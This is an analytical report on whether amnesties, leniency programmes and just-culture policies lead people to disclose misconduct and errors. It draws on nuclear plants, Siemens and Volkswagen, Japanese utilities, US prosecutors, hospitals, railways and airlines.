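For years, staff had seen boric acid building up on the lid, some of it rust-coloured. Fine rust particles also kept clogging the filters in the building's radiation monitors, so workers had to change filters every day or two that had once lasted for weeks. People entered these problems in the corrective action programme, but managers treated them as separate maintenance nuisances and put off a full cleaning and inspection of the lid. The company's own investigation blamed a focus on production, combined with doing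 the minimum needed to satisfy the regulator.

An amnesty would have done little for Davis-Besse, since its managers already had the information. A count of reports would also have been misleading, because each clogged filter could add another entry and make the staff look candid. The case fits well with Cortés's view that people report when they expect a response. An engineer has little reason to keep raising a problem if he has logged the same deposit at every refuelling and seen his managers restart the reactor each time.

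The legal consequences were harsher for some individuals than for the company. The operator, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the state of the lid, and in 2006 it paid $28 million under an agreement that avoided a trial. Prosecutors also charged individuals, and juries convicted two former employees. One of them, the engineer responsible for the reactor coolant system, said the company had fired him for raising safety concerns. Neither man had come forward to confess, so the case is not a direct test of leniency. But an engineer at another plant could reasonably conclude that a company can avoid prosecution by negotiating more easily than he can.

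### The Tennessee Valley Authority and Sellafield

Problems with how a company handles employees' safety concerns can last for years. In March 2016 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, that operators at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns. In August 2020 the NRC proposed a penalty of $606,942 for retaliation against two former TVA employees, about three times the total of all the penalties it proposed in 2025. TVA disputed the findings and asked for a hearing.

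It is hard to tell whether such penalties changed anything. Allegations about Watts Bar fell from 12 in 2023 to 3 in 2025, but in 2024 workers at Sequoyah, another TVA plant, made five retaliation complaints that met the standard for investigation, more than at any other reactor site. The NRC's table shows only one such complaint there in 2023. Meeting the standard doesn't prove a complaint. The rise could mean that managers were retaliating more, or that workers had become more willing to complain because they had seen the NRC act against TVA.

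Non-disclosure agreements can also keep employees quiet. In June 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the company running Sellafield, a large nuclear waste site in north-west England, had signed 16 of them in three years. The committee was also concerned about the culture at the site. Employers often use such agreements to settle ordinary disputes over pay or dismissal, so the number alone is not proof that Sellafield was hiding safety problems.

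British law voids any agreement that would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure, which includes many reports of danger to health and safety. Employees who have signed such an agreement can therefore still take a genuine safety concern to the nuclear regulator. However, they may not know this, and those who have just accepted payment for their silence may not want to risk a lawsuit.

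## Amnesties and leniency programmes in practice

Some employers offer protection to staff who disclose misconduct. Siemens and Volkswagen each announced an amnesty during a scandal. Governments more often run standing programmes with no deadline.

### Siemens

In November 2006 German police and tax inspectors raided the offices of the engineering company Siemens and the homes of its executives. techpartner.news reported six arrests and the seizure of more than 30,000 documents. Siemens at first insisted that individuals were responsible for the misconduct. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later counted at least 4,283 payments to bribe government officials, totalling about $1.4 billion, and found that employees at every level had taken part.

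Siemens hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton to investigate, and Siemens' new chief executive, Peter Loescher, offered an amnesty to employees who came forward with information. According to the Daily Herald's *VW offers some employees amnesty for information on cheating* (2015), the offer excluded former directors and was to last a month, but the company extended it by another month. It expired at the end of February 2008.

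Accounts of how many people responded differ widely. The Daily Herald gives "some forty", citing a study by the Institute of Business Ethics in London. Circle of 13 (2008), a blog relaying a Wall Street Journal report, gives 110. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because the Journal published it the week after the deadline, whereas the forty comes third-hand from an article written seven years later. The forty may be an early count, or it may cover only people who described the use of sham consultants to pass on bribes.

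These employees had recently seen what might happen to them if they kept quiet. Siemens had dismissed 140 people by November 2007, according to DW's *Siemens' Slush Fund* (2007).

Debevoise said the amnesty had generated significant new facts, CFO reported, and the SEC's account of the settlement, *Siemens Aktiengesellschaft*, describes it as essential to gathering facts. Neither was impartial, since Debevoise was running the investigation and the SEC wants other companies to cooperate in the same way. But Siemens' general counsel, Peter Solmssen, specified what the company had learned: "Who said what to whom and when." Bank records can show that money moved but seldom who approved a bribe.

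The amount of money under suspicion is a poor measure of the amnesty's contribution, because the company's estimate had already risen from €449 million to €1.3 billion by 8 November 2007, too early for the amnesty to have added much.

Siemens excluded former directors from its amnesty, which let it use what junior staff knew against the people who had run the company. The disclosures reportedly implicated former senior managers. In December 2009 six former directors agreed to pay damages, including €5 million from one former chief executive and €2 million from another, according to Silicon Republic's *Ex-Siemens directors to pay damages for bribery claims* (2009). Three others had settled earlier. It is unclear how much the amnesty contributed to these settlements, or whether Siemens kept its promise to everyone who used it.

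Offering leniency in return for naming more senior wrongdoers would not work with a technician who signed for an unchecked valve on his own initiative, because he has nobody more senior to name. His employer would instead be offering leniency to learn which valve to check.

Siemens also set up a permanent complaints system. It received more than 3,000 new internal complaints after the 2008 settlement, according to 100Reporters' *Siemens Confidential* (2015). The number the company substantiated rose, but the share of employees it punished for wrongdoing fell from 86 per cent just after the settlement to 63 per cent in 2012. Siemens may have become more lenient, or staff may have started to report smaller matters, which would be a good sign. The complaints far outnumber the disclosures under the amnesty, but most of them probably came from people with no misconduct of their own to confess.

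### Volkswagen

Volkswagen introduced its first formal amnesty in November 2015, two months after US regulators revealed that its diesel cars contained software to cheat emissions tests. Its internal inquiry was struggling because employees were reluctant to come forward, according to German press reports cited by the Anchorage Daily News (2015). The company already had an ombudsman's office for staff with concerns.

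Herbert Diess, the head of the Volkswagen brand, made the offer in a letter. Employees who contacted the investigators by 30 November would not lose their jobs, and the company would not claim damages from them. HRreview's *Troubled Volkswagen sets emissions scandal amnesty deadline for staff* adds that Volkswagen might still move them to other duties, depending on what they said. The promise about damages was valuable because the company had set aside €6.7 billion for recalls, and liability for even a tiny share of that would have ruined an engineer.

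Volkswagen's amnesty letter covered only employees under collective bargaining agreements, which left out senior managers. It also gave no protection against the criminal investigations already under way, as the Associated Press' *Volkswagen offers collective bargaining employees amnesty for info on emissions cheating* (2015) pointed out. Accepting the offer would have made an engineer's job safer, but it might have increased his legal risk, because prosecutors might obtain what he told the company's lawyers. He had only 18 days from the letter's publication to decide.

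Some Volkswagen employees had confessed without any amnesty. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *VW offers limited amnesty to workers for emission cheating information*, the company learned of a second problem, with its carbon dioxide figures, after staff admitted tampering with the data. They described pressure to meet the former chief executive's target, announced in 2012, of cutting emissions by 30 per cent by 2015.

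It is hard to say whether the amnesty added much to this without a reliable count of the people who used it and a record of what happened to them. Few other companies could provide such evidence, as Alexandra Wrage, whose organisation advises companies on bribery, told the Monitor that such amnesties were uncommon.

### Confession after exposure

Siemens and Volkswagen offered amnesty after outsiders had exposed the misconduct, when the people involved were already much more likely to be caught. This makes it difficult to tell how much the amnesties achieved.

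Suppose a clerk helped arrange bribes and would lose 100 if the company found out. He puts the chance of this at 10 per cent before the police raids and 60 per cent afterwards. An amnesty protects his job, but he would still face his colleagues' anger and some risk of prosecution, which together amount to a loss of 30.

| | Cost of silence | Cost of confessing without an amnesty | Cost of confessing with an amnesty |
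|---|---|---|---|
| Before the raids | 10 | 100 | 30 |
| After the raids | 60 | 100 | 30 |

The clerk confesses only if there have been both raids and an amnesty. Because he would come forward soon after the amnesty was announced, the company might conclude that the amnesty alone was enough. If another company copied the offer before any scandal, its clerks would stay silent.

The amnesty could also get credit for confessions that would have happened anyway. Investigators were questioning staff throughout, and some who used the amnesty might have talked in an ordinary interview a month later. The dates of the disclosures would help to settle this. If few people talked in the months before the offer, many while it was open and hardly any after it closed, the amnesty probably made a difference, although some of them may only have confessed sooner than they otherwise would have.

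A safety regulator most wants to hear about misconduct that nobody yet suspects. Japan's power companies disclosed a good deal of such misconduct in 2007, although the government had promised them nothing in return.

### Japan's power companies

In November 2006 Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), ordered the country's power companies to check all their plants for falsified data and missing permits. It had recently learned that some data about hydroelectric dams had been wrong and that companies had done some construction without following the rules. All 12 companies reported by 30 March 2007.

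The most serious events disclosed were nuclear chain reactions that had started by accident in reactors that were shut down. On 15 March Hokuriku Electric announced that it had concealed such an event at its Shika plant in June 1999, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *On Ensuring Transparency and the Public's Confidence in the Safety Assurance* (2007). Somebody had operated the wrong valves during a test, and three of the reactor's 89 control rods, which hold back the chain reaction, slipped out of position. The reaction lasted 15 minutes. A week later the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) disclosed that an accidental chain reaction at Fukushima in November 1978 had lasted seven and a half hours. Japan Press Weekly's *Electric power companies report 97 of irregularity cases at N-plant operations* (2007) says the operator took five hours to realise what was happening. Staff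 then falsified the operating log.

Two more companies, Chubu and Tohoku, admitted similar incidents after Hokuriku did, according to World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2*. If TEPCO had warned other operators in 1978, Hokuriku might have prevented its own accident 21 years later. Hokuriku gained nothing by disclosing before the others, since NISA immediately ordered it to shut the reactor for checks.

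In August 2002 a whistleblower revealed that TEPCO had falsified inspection records. The company had to close all 17 of its reactors, and four directors resigned, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Nuclear State and Industry*, an article by an anti-nuclear group. TEPCO then spent about five months checking its nuclear records but missed every nuclear case that it later reported in 2007. Its *Report on Company-Wide Measures to Prevent Recurrence* (2007) explains that the paperwork for these cases had either looked consistent or fallen outside the scope of the check.

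| | Check after the 2002 scandal | Check of 2006 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | Comparing records with each other | Asking people, then searching for documents to confirm what they said |
| Period covered | 14 years for the reactor itself, less for other equipment | No limit |
| Scale | About 7.96 million pages | 7,246 people questioned about nuclear plants, counting repeats |
| Who was questioned | People connected with a discrepancy | Staff, retired staff, contractors and manufacturers |

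In the second check, TEPCO sent questionnaires to 233 people with experience of inspections and held group discussions with 1,874 others, about nine-tenths of the technical staff at its nuclear plants. It also interviewed 60 people who had worked on inspections for many years, including some who had retired. Some of those questioned volunteered information, which investigators used to decide which internal documents to examine. People who had kept a secret for years also knew that the company was questioning everyone else who knew about it.

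TEPCO gave much of the credit to a change in its culture. Staff told its investigators that in 2002 nobody would have felt able to raise falsification unprompted, and the company said its ethics programme had since changed this. But TEPCO had a reason to praise a programme it had promised to the public. These cases also stayed hidden for more than three years after the programme began, even though staff had an advice line. They came out when the government demanded answers and managers asked almost everyone. A better climate may have made staff more willing to answer honestly, but it apparently did not lead them to come forward unasked.

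The government's orders did not promise leniency. The four reprinted in TEPCO's report require facts, causes and preventive measures but offer nothing in return. Some people may still have expected forgiveness. Kansai Electric's *Report on Inspection Results for Power Generation Facilities* (2007) describes the questioning of about 5,000 employees as part of an effort to settle past misconduct, and NISA used the same phrase for one of its aims. It is less clear what the companies told their staff about discipline.

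The sanctions were mild. On 7 May 2007 NISA ordered changes to the safety rules at seven nuclear plants, and ten companies had to change the rules for their hydroelectric and thermal plants. NISA also stopped the use of two dams until their owners could show the dams were safe. NISA's *Action Plan for 30 Measures* (2007) also lists extra inspections for nine reactors and special supervisors for the seven nuclear plants. None of the companies contested the orders. NISA suspended no licences, and Nuke Info Tokyo complained that such lenient treatment would not prevent future misconduct. After the 2002 scandal, by contrast, the government had suspended one Fukushima reactor for a year over a falsified test of its containment vessel.

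Companies received leniency only after they had disclosed, so it cannot have been an incentive unless they guessed it was coming. It might still influence what they do next time. Companies that remember 2007 may expect mild treatment if they confess, but they may also conclude that hiding an accident for decades carries little penalty.

Much of what the companies admitted was also too old to get the people involved into trouble. Tohoku Electric had failed to report an automatic reactor shutdown in 1998, but the time limit for legal action had passed, according to World Nuclear News' *Tohoku admits secret shutdown* (2007). All 20 of TEPCO's nuclear cases dated from before the 2002 scandal. NISA noted that no company had reported unlawful falsification at a nuclear plant since October 2003, when a new inspection system began, and concluded that the system was working. The Japan Atomic Energy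 Commission accepted NISA's response as appropriate.

This was a generous reading, because staff have more to fear from admitting something they did last year than something a retired colleague did in 1985. TEPCO did report three cases from after 2002 at its thermal plants and one at a hydroelectric plant. But the questioning missed at least one case, which the manufacturer Hitachi revealed on 6 April, a week after TEPCO had reported its results. In 1988 TEPCO had asked Hitachi to put the serial number of a faulty control rod mechanism on a new one, so that the replacement could avoid a government inspection. Two of the four people involved still worked at TEPCO.

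The totals are also hard to interpret. Nuke Info Tokyo counted 10,646 irregularities across the industry, 455 of them nuclear, while newspapers reported 97 nuclear cases. The difference probably depends on whether similar incidents are counted separately or together. Many of the irregularities were also trivial. TEPCO's *Report on Inspection Results* (2007) includes 3,388 unapproved works at its hydroelectric plants, on items such as signs, water gauges and handrails. TEPCO graded only four of its nuclear cases as breaches of both the law and its safety rules, and a regulator could learn more from those four than from the thousands of unapproved works.

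The industry tried to make such disclosure routine. TEPCO promised a system to help staff raise problems themselves, and the companies' joint plan of July 2007 had a heading on speaking up about misconduct. The results could be limited, as at Chubu Electric, which had reported 123 nuclear irregularities in 2007, more than any company except TEPCO. In February 2025 a whistleblower told the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the present regulator, that Chubu had selected data that understated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant. The regulator did not announce the case at first, partly to protect the whistleblower, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. Chubu confirmed the fraud that December. In July 2026 the regulator said the company had overwritten data after the investigation began, and its chairman suspected a cover-up, according to Jiji Press'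 *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

### Standing leniency for companies

The US Justice Department's leniency programme for price-fixing, which it rewrote in August 1993, is one of the best studied. From then on, the first company to confess before an investigation began automatically escaped prosecution, and so did any of its employees who admitted their part and cooperated. A company could also qualify after an investigation had started. Because the offer is permanent, researchers can look for its effects on undetected cartels.

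Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, examined every price-fixing case that the department brought over 20 years. Discoveries rose around the time of the reform and then fell below their earlier level. One would expect this pattern if leniency both exposed existing cartels and deterred new ones, whereas a rise alone would not suggest deterrence. Suppose there were 100 cartels and the department found 10 a year. If leniency increased the rate of discovery by about 60 per cent, the department would find 16 in the first year. If fewer cartels then formed, so that only 50 existed, it would find 8 a year.

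Miller estimated that the reform raised the detection rate by 62 per cent and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59 per cent. These figures depend on his model, since nobody can count the cartels that were never found. The later fall in discoveries could also have occurred because the remaining cartels learned to hide better, or because the department spent its time on a few large cases. Still, this is stronger evidence of deterrence than either of the company amnesties provides, and it suggests that the harmful side effects in some economic models did not outweigh the benefits in practice.

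The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar programme for pollution. A company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the punitive part of the penalty.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) studied the programme and found that regulators inspected plants less often after they disclosed violations, and that those plants improved their compliance and environmental performance. Plants chose whether to disclose, so those that did may already have been more careful. That would seriously weaken any claim that disclosure makes a plant safer. It matters less to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, who needs to know only whether plants that disclose can be trusted with fewer visits. A plant could still disclose minor violations to hide worse ones.

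Even under a standing programme, disclosure depends partly on the threat of enforcement. In an earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, or if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. This fits the example of the clerk, who needed both a threat and an offer.

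In all these programmes the company decides whether to report misconduct, usually with legal advice. The price-fixing policy protects employees who cooperate, but a manager at a polluting plant might still dismiss the worker whose mistake the company reported.

### The Justice Department's scheme for individuals

In April 2024 the Justice Department began offering individuals protection from prosecution, which Volkswagen could not do. Under the department's pilot programme, a person who took part in certain kinds of corporate crime can get a non-prosecution agreement by confessing. Federal prosecutors in New York had introduced their own programme a few months earlier, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Criminal Division Initiates Self-Disclosure Pilot Program for Individuals*.

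To qualify for the agreement, a person must disclose everything, including the full extent of his own role, give prosecutors substantial help, give up any profit from the crime and compensate the victims. Anyone who meets all these conditions is certain to get an agreement, according to the National Law Review, and prosecutors may still grant one at their discretion to someone who falls short. The scheme excludes top executives and the people who led the crime, according to *DOJ Announces New Pilot Program for Voluntary Self-Disclosures*, because investigators want the followers to give evidence against the leaders. Siemens and Volkswagen made similar exclusions for a similar purpose.

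The department also requires information that it did not already have, Legal Newsline reports. This usually excludes people who wait until prosecutors know about the crime. But people may still come forward because they have heard that an investigation is about to start, so even an early confession does not prove that the offer would persuade those who feel safe from detection.

The scheme appears to still be open. At the end of May 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice had an intake form online, *Criminal Division Pilot Program on Voluntary Self-Disclosures for Individuals*, although it had archived Argentieri's original announcement, *Criminal Division's Voluntary Self-Disclosures Pilot Program for Individuals*. People can apply without a lawyer, which makes the scheme easier to use but also riskier, because applicants describe their crimes before they have an agreement and could misjudge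 whether they qualify. To assess how well the scheme works, outsiders would need to know how many people have applied and how many the department has turned away.

The scheme would probably do little for the technician with the unchecked valve. It covers the department's enforcement priorities, which are mainly fraud, bribery and other financial crimes, so a false inspection record might not qualify. If it did, the agreement would bind only that part of the department, not his employer or the NRC. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, had their jobs protected but could still be jailed.

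The scheme also gives an employee a reason to go to prosecutors before he tells his own company. One senior official said that it "ratchets up the pressure on companies" to come forward quickly, according to Cass, Clark and colleagues, in *Criminal Division of U.S. Department of Justice Announces Pilot Program*. Since 2026, companies that report themselves to federal prosecutors in Manhattan have been able to get, within a few weeks, a conditional promise not to prosecute, Boies Schiller Flexner notes. If an employee confesses to his manager and the company reports the crime first, prosecutors already have the information and he may lose his chance of an agreement. This competition helps prosecutors get evidence of past fraud, but it could cause harm in a plant with a faulty valve, because the manager who can have the valve checked that afternoon may hear about it only after prosecutors do.

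## Surveys and workplace trials in hospitals and transport

Amnesties and leniency schemes mostly deal with serious misconduct, but much of what insiders could report is more ordinary, such as a wrong dose or a missed step in a procedure. They would normally report it to someone at their workplace. Researchers have studied such reports by comparing hospital wards, following employers that stopped punishing errors, and asking staff why they report or keep quiet.

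### Drug errors on eight hospital units

An evening nurse checking a heart surgery patient found a bag of lidocaine, which steadies the heartbeat, hanging in place of heparin, which prevents clots. The patient had been on the unit for more than 24 hours, and at least six professionals who shared responsibility for the patient's care had missed the error. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) asked whether some teams catch such errors better than others. She expected well-led teams to have fewer errors.

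Edmondson studied eight units, chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators working independently of her counted drug errors that had harmed a patient or could have. They read patients' charts, visited the units every day and collected confidential written reports. She sent a questionnaire about leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 returned it.

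The units' error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days, and units whose staff rated their nurse manager more highly had more errors. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Staff rating of the nurse manager | All detected errors | Errors known only from voluntary reports | Errors also found in charts |
|---|---|---|---|
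| Coaching | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Setting direction | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.41 |

The well-led units might have made more errors or admitted more of them. If they had made more, the investigators should also have found more in the charts. But the link with leadership was strong only for errors that staff had volunteered, which suggests that staff in those units were more willing to report. Unpreventable harm from drugs was unrelated to leadership. Edmondson also allowed for the possibility that the better-led units had sicker patients, which made the relationship slightly stronger.

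A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, watched and interviewed staff in each unit and ranked the eight units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates in all but one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager made her feel "on trial". Another nurse in a punitive unit described being treated like a naughty two-year-old, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001).

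With only eight units, chance could explain the gap between 0.79 and 0.31. Edmondson's direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with error rates, which was not statistically significant. Charts aren't a fully independent check, because the staff write them. Edmondson accepted that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed, and that she had no direct evidence that open units made fewer errors.

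Still, a hospital that ranked these units by detected errors would probably have reprimanded its most candid staff. Units within the same hospital also differed, so a hospital-wide policy may matter less to a nurse than her manager does.

### Just culture across US hospitals

By 2018 most American hospitals said they had a just culture, which excuses honest error and punishes recklessness. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, surveyed 270 hospitals and compared their answers with published quality ratings and a national survey of hospital staff. He found no association between just culture and the quality ratings, and staff reported no improvement in how their hospitals responded to error.

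Of the 270 hospitals, 211 had adopted just culture. Physician's Weekly (2018) noted that only 25 named self-reporting among their three main sources of cases for peer review, in which clinicians examine each other's work. Hospitals with a just culture were no more likely to do so. Even so, more than half of hospitals thought the policy had helped. HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals* quotes Edwards as writing that "self-reporting would be career suicide" in such a hostile environment.

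These results are stronger evidence against adopting just culture only in name than against changing how staff are treated. Edwards did not measure what each hospital had changed, and when he spoke to some of the hospitals afterwards, they meant different things by the term. Some applied it only to nurses. Managers also rated their hospital's response to error about 20 per cent higher than other staff did, so they could sincerely report a just culture that nurses had not noticed. At one hospital, union leaders expected more people to lose their jobs under the policy, which was a reasonable fear because a policy that defines recklessness also sets out whom managers may punish.

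The national survey comes from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US government. American Medical News (2012) reported results from nearly 600,000 staff. Half believed their hospital held mistakes against them, and nearly two-thirds worried that mistakes went into their personnel file. About a fifth of hospitals had improved on this part of the survey, but 16 per cent had got worse.

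By 2018 the average positive score for this part was still only 47 per cent. In the 2024 survey, 64 per cent of staff said that their hospital tried to learn from mistakes and treated the people who made them fairly, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because AHRQ had rewritten the questions in between. It had also added a "don't know" option, which raises the percentage of positive answers, according to a presentation from the Nebraska Hospital Association.

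The mix of hospitals may also have changed. Hospitals choose whether to submit their results, according to AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*, and the number taking part fell from more than 1,110 in 2012 to 445 in 2024. If the hospitals with the most frightened staff stopped submitting, the average would rise even if no one felt safer. The next results, which hospitals were due to submit in June 2026, should allow a fairer comparison with 2024 because the questions are now more alike.

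A hospital can keep its promises to staff and still be unable to protect them from prosecution. In 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, of criminally negligent homicide over a fatal drug error that she had admitted immediately. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, wrote that nurses had feared individual blame even before the verdict, and that their leaders now had to restore lost faith in just culture.

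### Fewer suspensions at Mersey Care

Mersey Care, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that provides mental health and community care around Liverpool, did more than rewrite its policy. In 2014 it had many disciplinary cases, and about half of its clinical staff felt inhibited from speaking out when something went wrong. It first tried to improve and speed up the disciplinary process, but this didn't reduce the number of cases.

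Over the next 18 months, the trust's managers stopped suspending staff after an incident unless there was evidence of a threat. They held conversations with everyone involved about who had been hurt and what those people needed, instead of investigating a suspected offender. This approach is known as restorative justice. They also cut the wait for a first review from five working days to 72 hours.

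In *Restorative Just Culture*, Kaur, de Boer and colleagues found that disciplinary and suspension cases in the trust's two operational units fell from 66 to 37. Reports of adverse events rose by 7 to 18 per cent a year from 2014 to 2017. Requests for counselling also rose, from an average of 283 a year to 378.

The fall in suspensions is poor evidence that staff behaved differently, because the trust had told its managers to stop suspending people. The rise in reports is more interesting, but the period starts well before the new approach took effect in 2016. Kaur and colleagues also had to assume that the number of actual incidents stayed about the same. Staff across the NHS were rating incident reporting as fairer and more effective in these years, and the ratings improved faster after a public inquiry into poor hospital care reported in 2013. Without a similar trust for comparison, nobody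 can tell how much of the rise at Mersey Care was part of this national trend.

The evaluation was not fully independent either, because two of its five authors were the trust's chief executive and its director of workforce. The researchers interviewed managers and other senior staff instead of the nurses and care workers who would have to make the reports. To estimate a saving of about £2.5 million, the researchers assumed that the new approach had caused half of the fall in costs.

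Later claims are larger. Northumbria University, which runs courses on the approach jointly with the trust, reports an 85 per cent fall in disciplinary investigations and a 95 per cent fall in suspensions. The Social Partnership Forum reports a 54 per cent fall in investigations across two clinical divisions in the first two years. According to NHS North West Leadership Academy's *Sustaining cultural improvement through change*, Mersey Care also grew from 3,000 staff in 2016 to 11,000 in 2021, mainly by taking over other organisations. The later figures therefore partly describe different staff. At most, Mersey Care's experience suggests that an employer can discipline far fewer people without a fall in reporting.

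### Close calls on American railways

American railways have tried something closer to the pilots' system. In 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration, the rail safety regulator, began testing its Confidential Close Call Reporting System at a Union Pacific site in Nebraska. It later added sites at Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak.

On a railway that has joined the confidential reporting system, a driver who runs a train through wrongly set points without derailing can report it to an outside body, now NASA, which removes his name. A team from the unions, the railway and the FRA then looks for the cause and recommends changes. If the event qualifies, the railway will not discipline him and the FRA will not penalise him. Serious accidents and deliberate violations do not qualify. An airline can still discipline a pilot who has reported to NASA, whereas a participating railway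 gives up that power for qualifying events.

The FRA's evaluators reported fewer derailments at a pilot site, less discipline, and better relations between managers and unions. As at Mersey Care, some of the fall in discipline follows directly from the agreement. Derailments are a better measure because they are much harder to hide than close calls. But the sites volunteered, and a railway whose managers and unions can agree on such a system may already have been improving.

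Railways and unions have disagreed over events that managers already know about. Suppose the driver thinks managers have a 30 per cent chance of finding out about the points from damage or a colleague, and that discipline would mean a loss of 100 for him.

| | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Promise covers events the railway already knows about | 30 | 0 |
| Promise excludes them | 30 | 30 |

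If the promise of protection from discipline excludes events that managers already know about, a driver involved in one gains no protection by reporting it, though he might still do so out of concern for the next driver. The railways object that if the promise covers everything, a driver who knows that managers have caught him can escape discipline by filing a report. The head of the FAA raised a similar objection about pilots in 1979. A rule that protected a driver only if he reported before managers confronted him would meet part of this objection.

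By 2023 none of the largest freight railways was taking part in the US federal confidential close-call reporting system. After a train carrying dangerous chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, that February, all of them promised to join, but talks with the unions stalled over discipline. Norfolk Southern joined first, in January 2024, with a trial for about 1,000 drivers and conductors, and BNSF followed with one for its dispatchers. These trials covered only a small part of the workforce, far short of what the railways had promised in 2023.

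### Confessing to get it over with

People who fear punishment may report an incident too briefly for the report to be useful. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, followed an organisation for two years as it stopped punishing people who reported incidents. They don't name it, but it was probably an air traffic control provider, since Laursen is a controller who had introduced a new non-punitive reporting system. The organisation had 1,400 employees, 400 of whom did the operational work.

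At first, anyone involved in an incident had to report it to a line manager, who usually responded with a reminder to be careful or with extra training. About six months into the study, the organisation set up a safety office staffed by fellow operators. Employees could now report to this office instead, and nobody outside it would know who they were.

Most earlier researchers had concluded that fear of punishment discourages reporting, and Dekker and Laursen wanted to know whether anything else mattered. They found that employees under the old system had been quick to confess an error to their manager, because others would probably have reported it if they hadn't, with worse consequences for them. A brief admission also satisfied the manager, who then asked no more questions and often didn't report the incident to the regulator. One employee said, "I didn't tell the truth about what took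 place", and added that the manager had encouraged this by assuming a single cause.

So fear affected what people said more than whether they reported. This fits the economic models, in which a high chance of detection makes people confess. But the models also assume that a confession is complete, or at least that an inspector can check it. These managers did not want to check, and the organisation kept having the same incidents with different people.

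After the change, the number of reports rose and their content improved. Staff said they were more willing to report mainly because they could "make a difference", and secondly because they would not be punished. One recalled that under the old system "you were placed in the hot seat and you felt guilty." Staff also liked talking to a colleague who understood the job and being able to comment on the findings before publication.

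This evidence is useful on motives but weak on causes. Dekker and Laursen give no count of the reports or the interviews, and they were closely involved with the new safety office. The organisation also changed who received reports, how confidential they were and how it responded to them, all at the same time. Staff who no longer expect a reprimand may talk about other things, even if those things became possible only because the reprimands ended.

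Unlike these employees, the technician who signed for an unchecked valve has no reason to confess before someone else reports him, because nobody else saw what he did.

### Pilots who report their own violations

Employees sometimes report deliberate violations that they could have kept to themselves. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* describes 1,744 voluntary reports that pilots at a European airline filed between 2002 and 2019 about their own errors and violations. The pilots could report openly or confidentially, and 60 per cent of the reports were confidential.

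About 16 per cent of the reports (282) concerned violations. Of these, 130 were routine violations, the kind that many colleagues also commit. Pilots were more likely to use confidential reports for these than for other incidents. Only 39 were extreme violations, which the researchers associated with a lack of discipline. Confidential reports also contained more factors contributing to the incident, an average of 1.76 compared with 1.22 in open reports.

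These pilots went further than most just-culture policies require, because such policies usually promise nothing to people who break rules on purpose. But nobody knows how many violations went unreported. Extreme violations may have been rare, or pilots may not have reported them. Pilots also rarely reported bad decisions, such as landing with less fuel than the law requires, and in an earlier survey they had said they were unlikely to report them.

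The difference in detail may arise because pilots choose the confidential form for complicated incidents, which have more causes to describe. The researchers had no dates or ranks for the reports, so they could not check whether candour had changed over the 17 years or differed between captains and co-pilots. The airline already monitored flight data and sometimes required a pilot to explain an extreme deviation. The researchers excluded these required reports, but a pilot who expected such a request might well have reported first.

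### What reporters want besides protection

Staff often say that they stop reporting because nothing happens when they do. In *Mersey Care's Journey to Restorative Just Culture* (Rafferty, 2024), the trust's chief executive listed a lack of feedback and learning alongside the fear of dismissal when he explained why the trust had changed. *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* gives both fear of blame and doubt that reporting leads to improvement as reasons for nurses' reluctance to report. This is consistent with what Dekker and Laursen heard, although staff may find it easier to tell an interviewer that management ignores reports than to admit to being frightened or ashamed.

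Employees may not trust whoever receives their reports, even where a company has several reporting channels. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, Congress ordered a review of the company's safety culture, and a panel of experts appointed by the FAA published its report in February 2024. The panel held more than 250 interviews and studied over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. It also found that some employees doubted the company's reporting systems would keep communication open and protect them from retaliation.

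The panel's interviewees included Boeing engineers who check aircraft on behalf of the FAA. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate through the engineers' pay or furlough ranking. An engineer who reports a design fault might therefore keep his job but lose money. A guarantee against dismissal would not cover this, and he would have trouble proving that a small pay rise was retaliation.

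Interviews are a good way to find this kind of distrust, but they can't show how many reports it prevented. As with the nuclear regulator's staff interviews, the answers also depend on whom the interviewers choose and whether those people trust them.

Some people stay silent because they don't know what to report. An airport told the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, that its incident reports increased after it trained staff, many of whom had not known what counted as an incident or how to report one. Incidents may also have become more common, but better reporting is a plausible explanation, and training is much cheaper than an amnesty. A hospital renamed its incident reports "condition reports" so that filing one would seem less like an accusation. A year later, staff were reporting more minor problems and there were fewer severe events.

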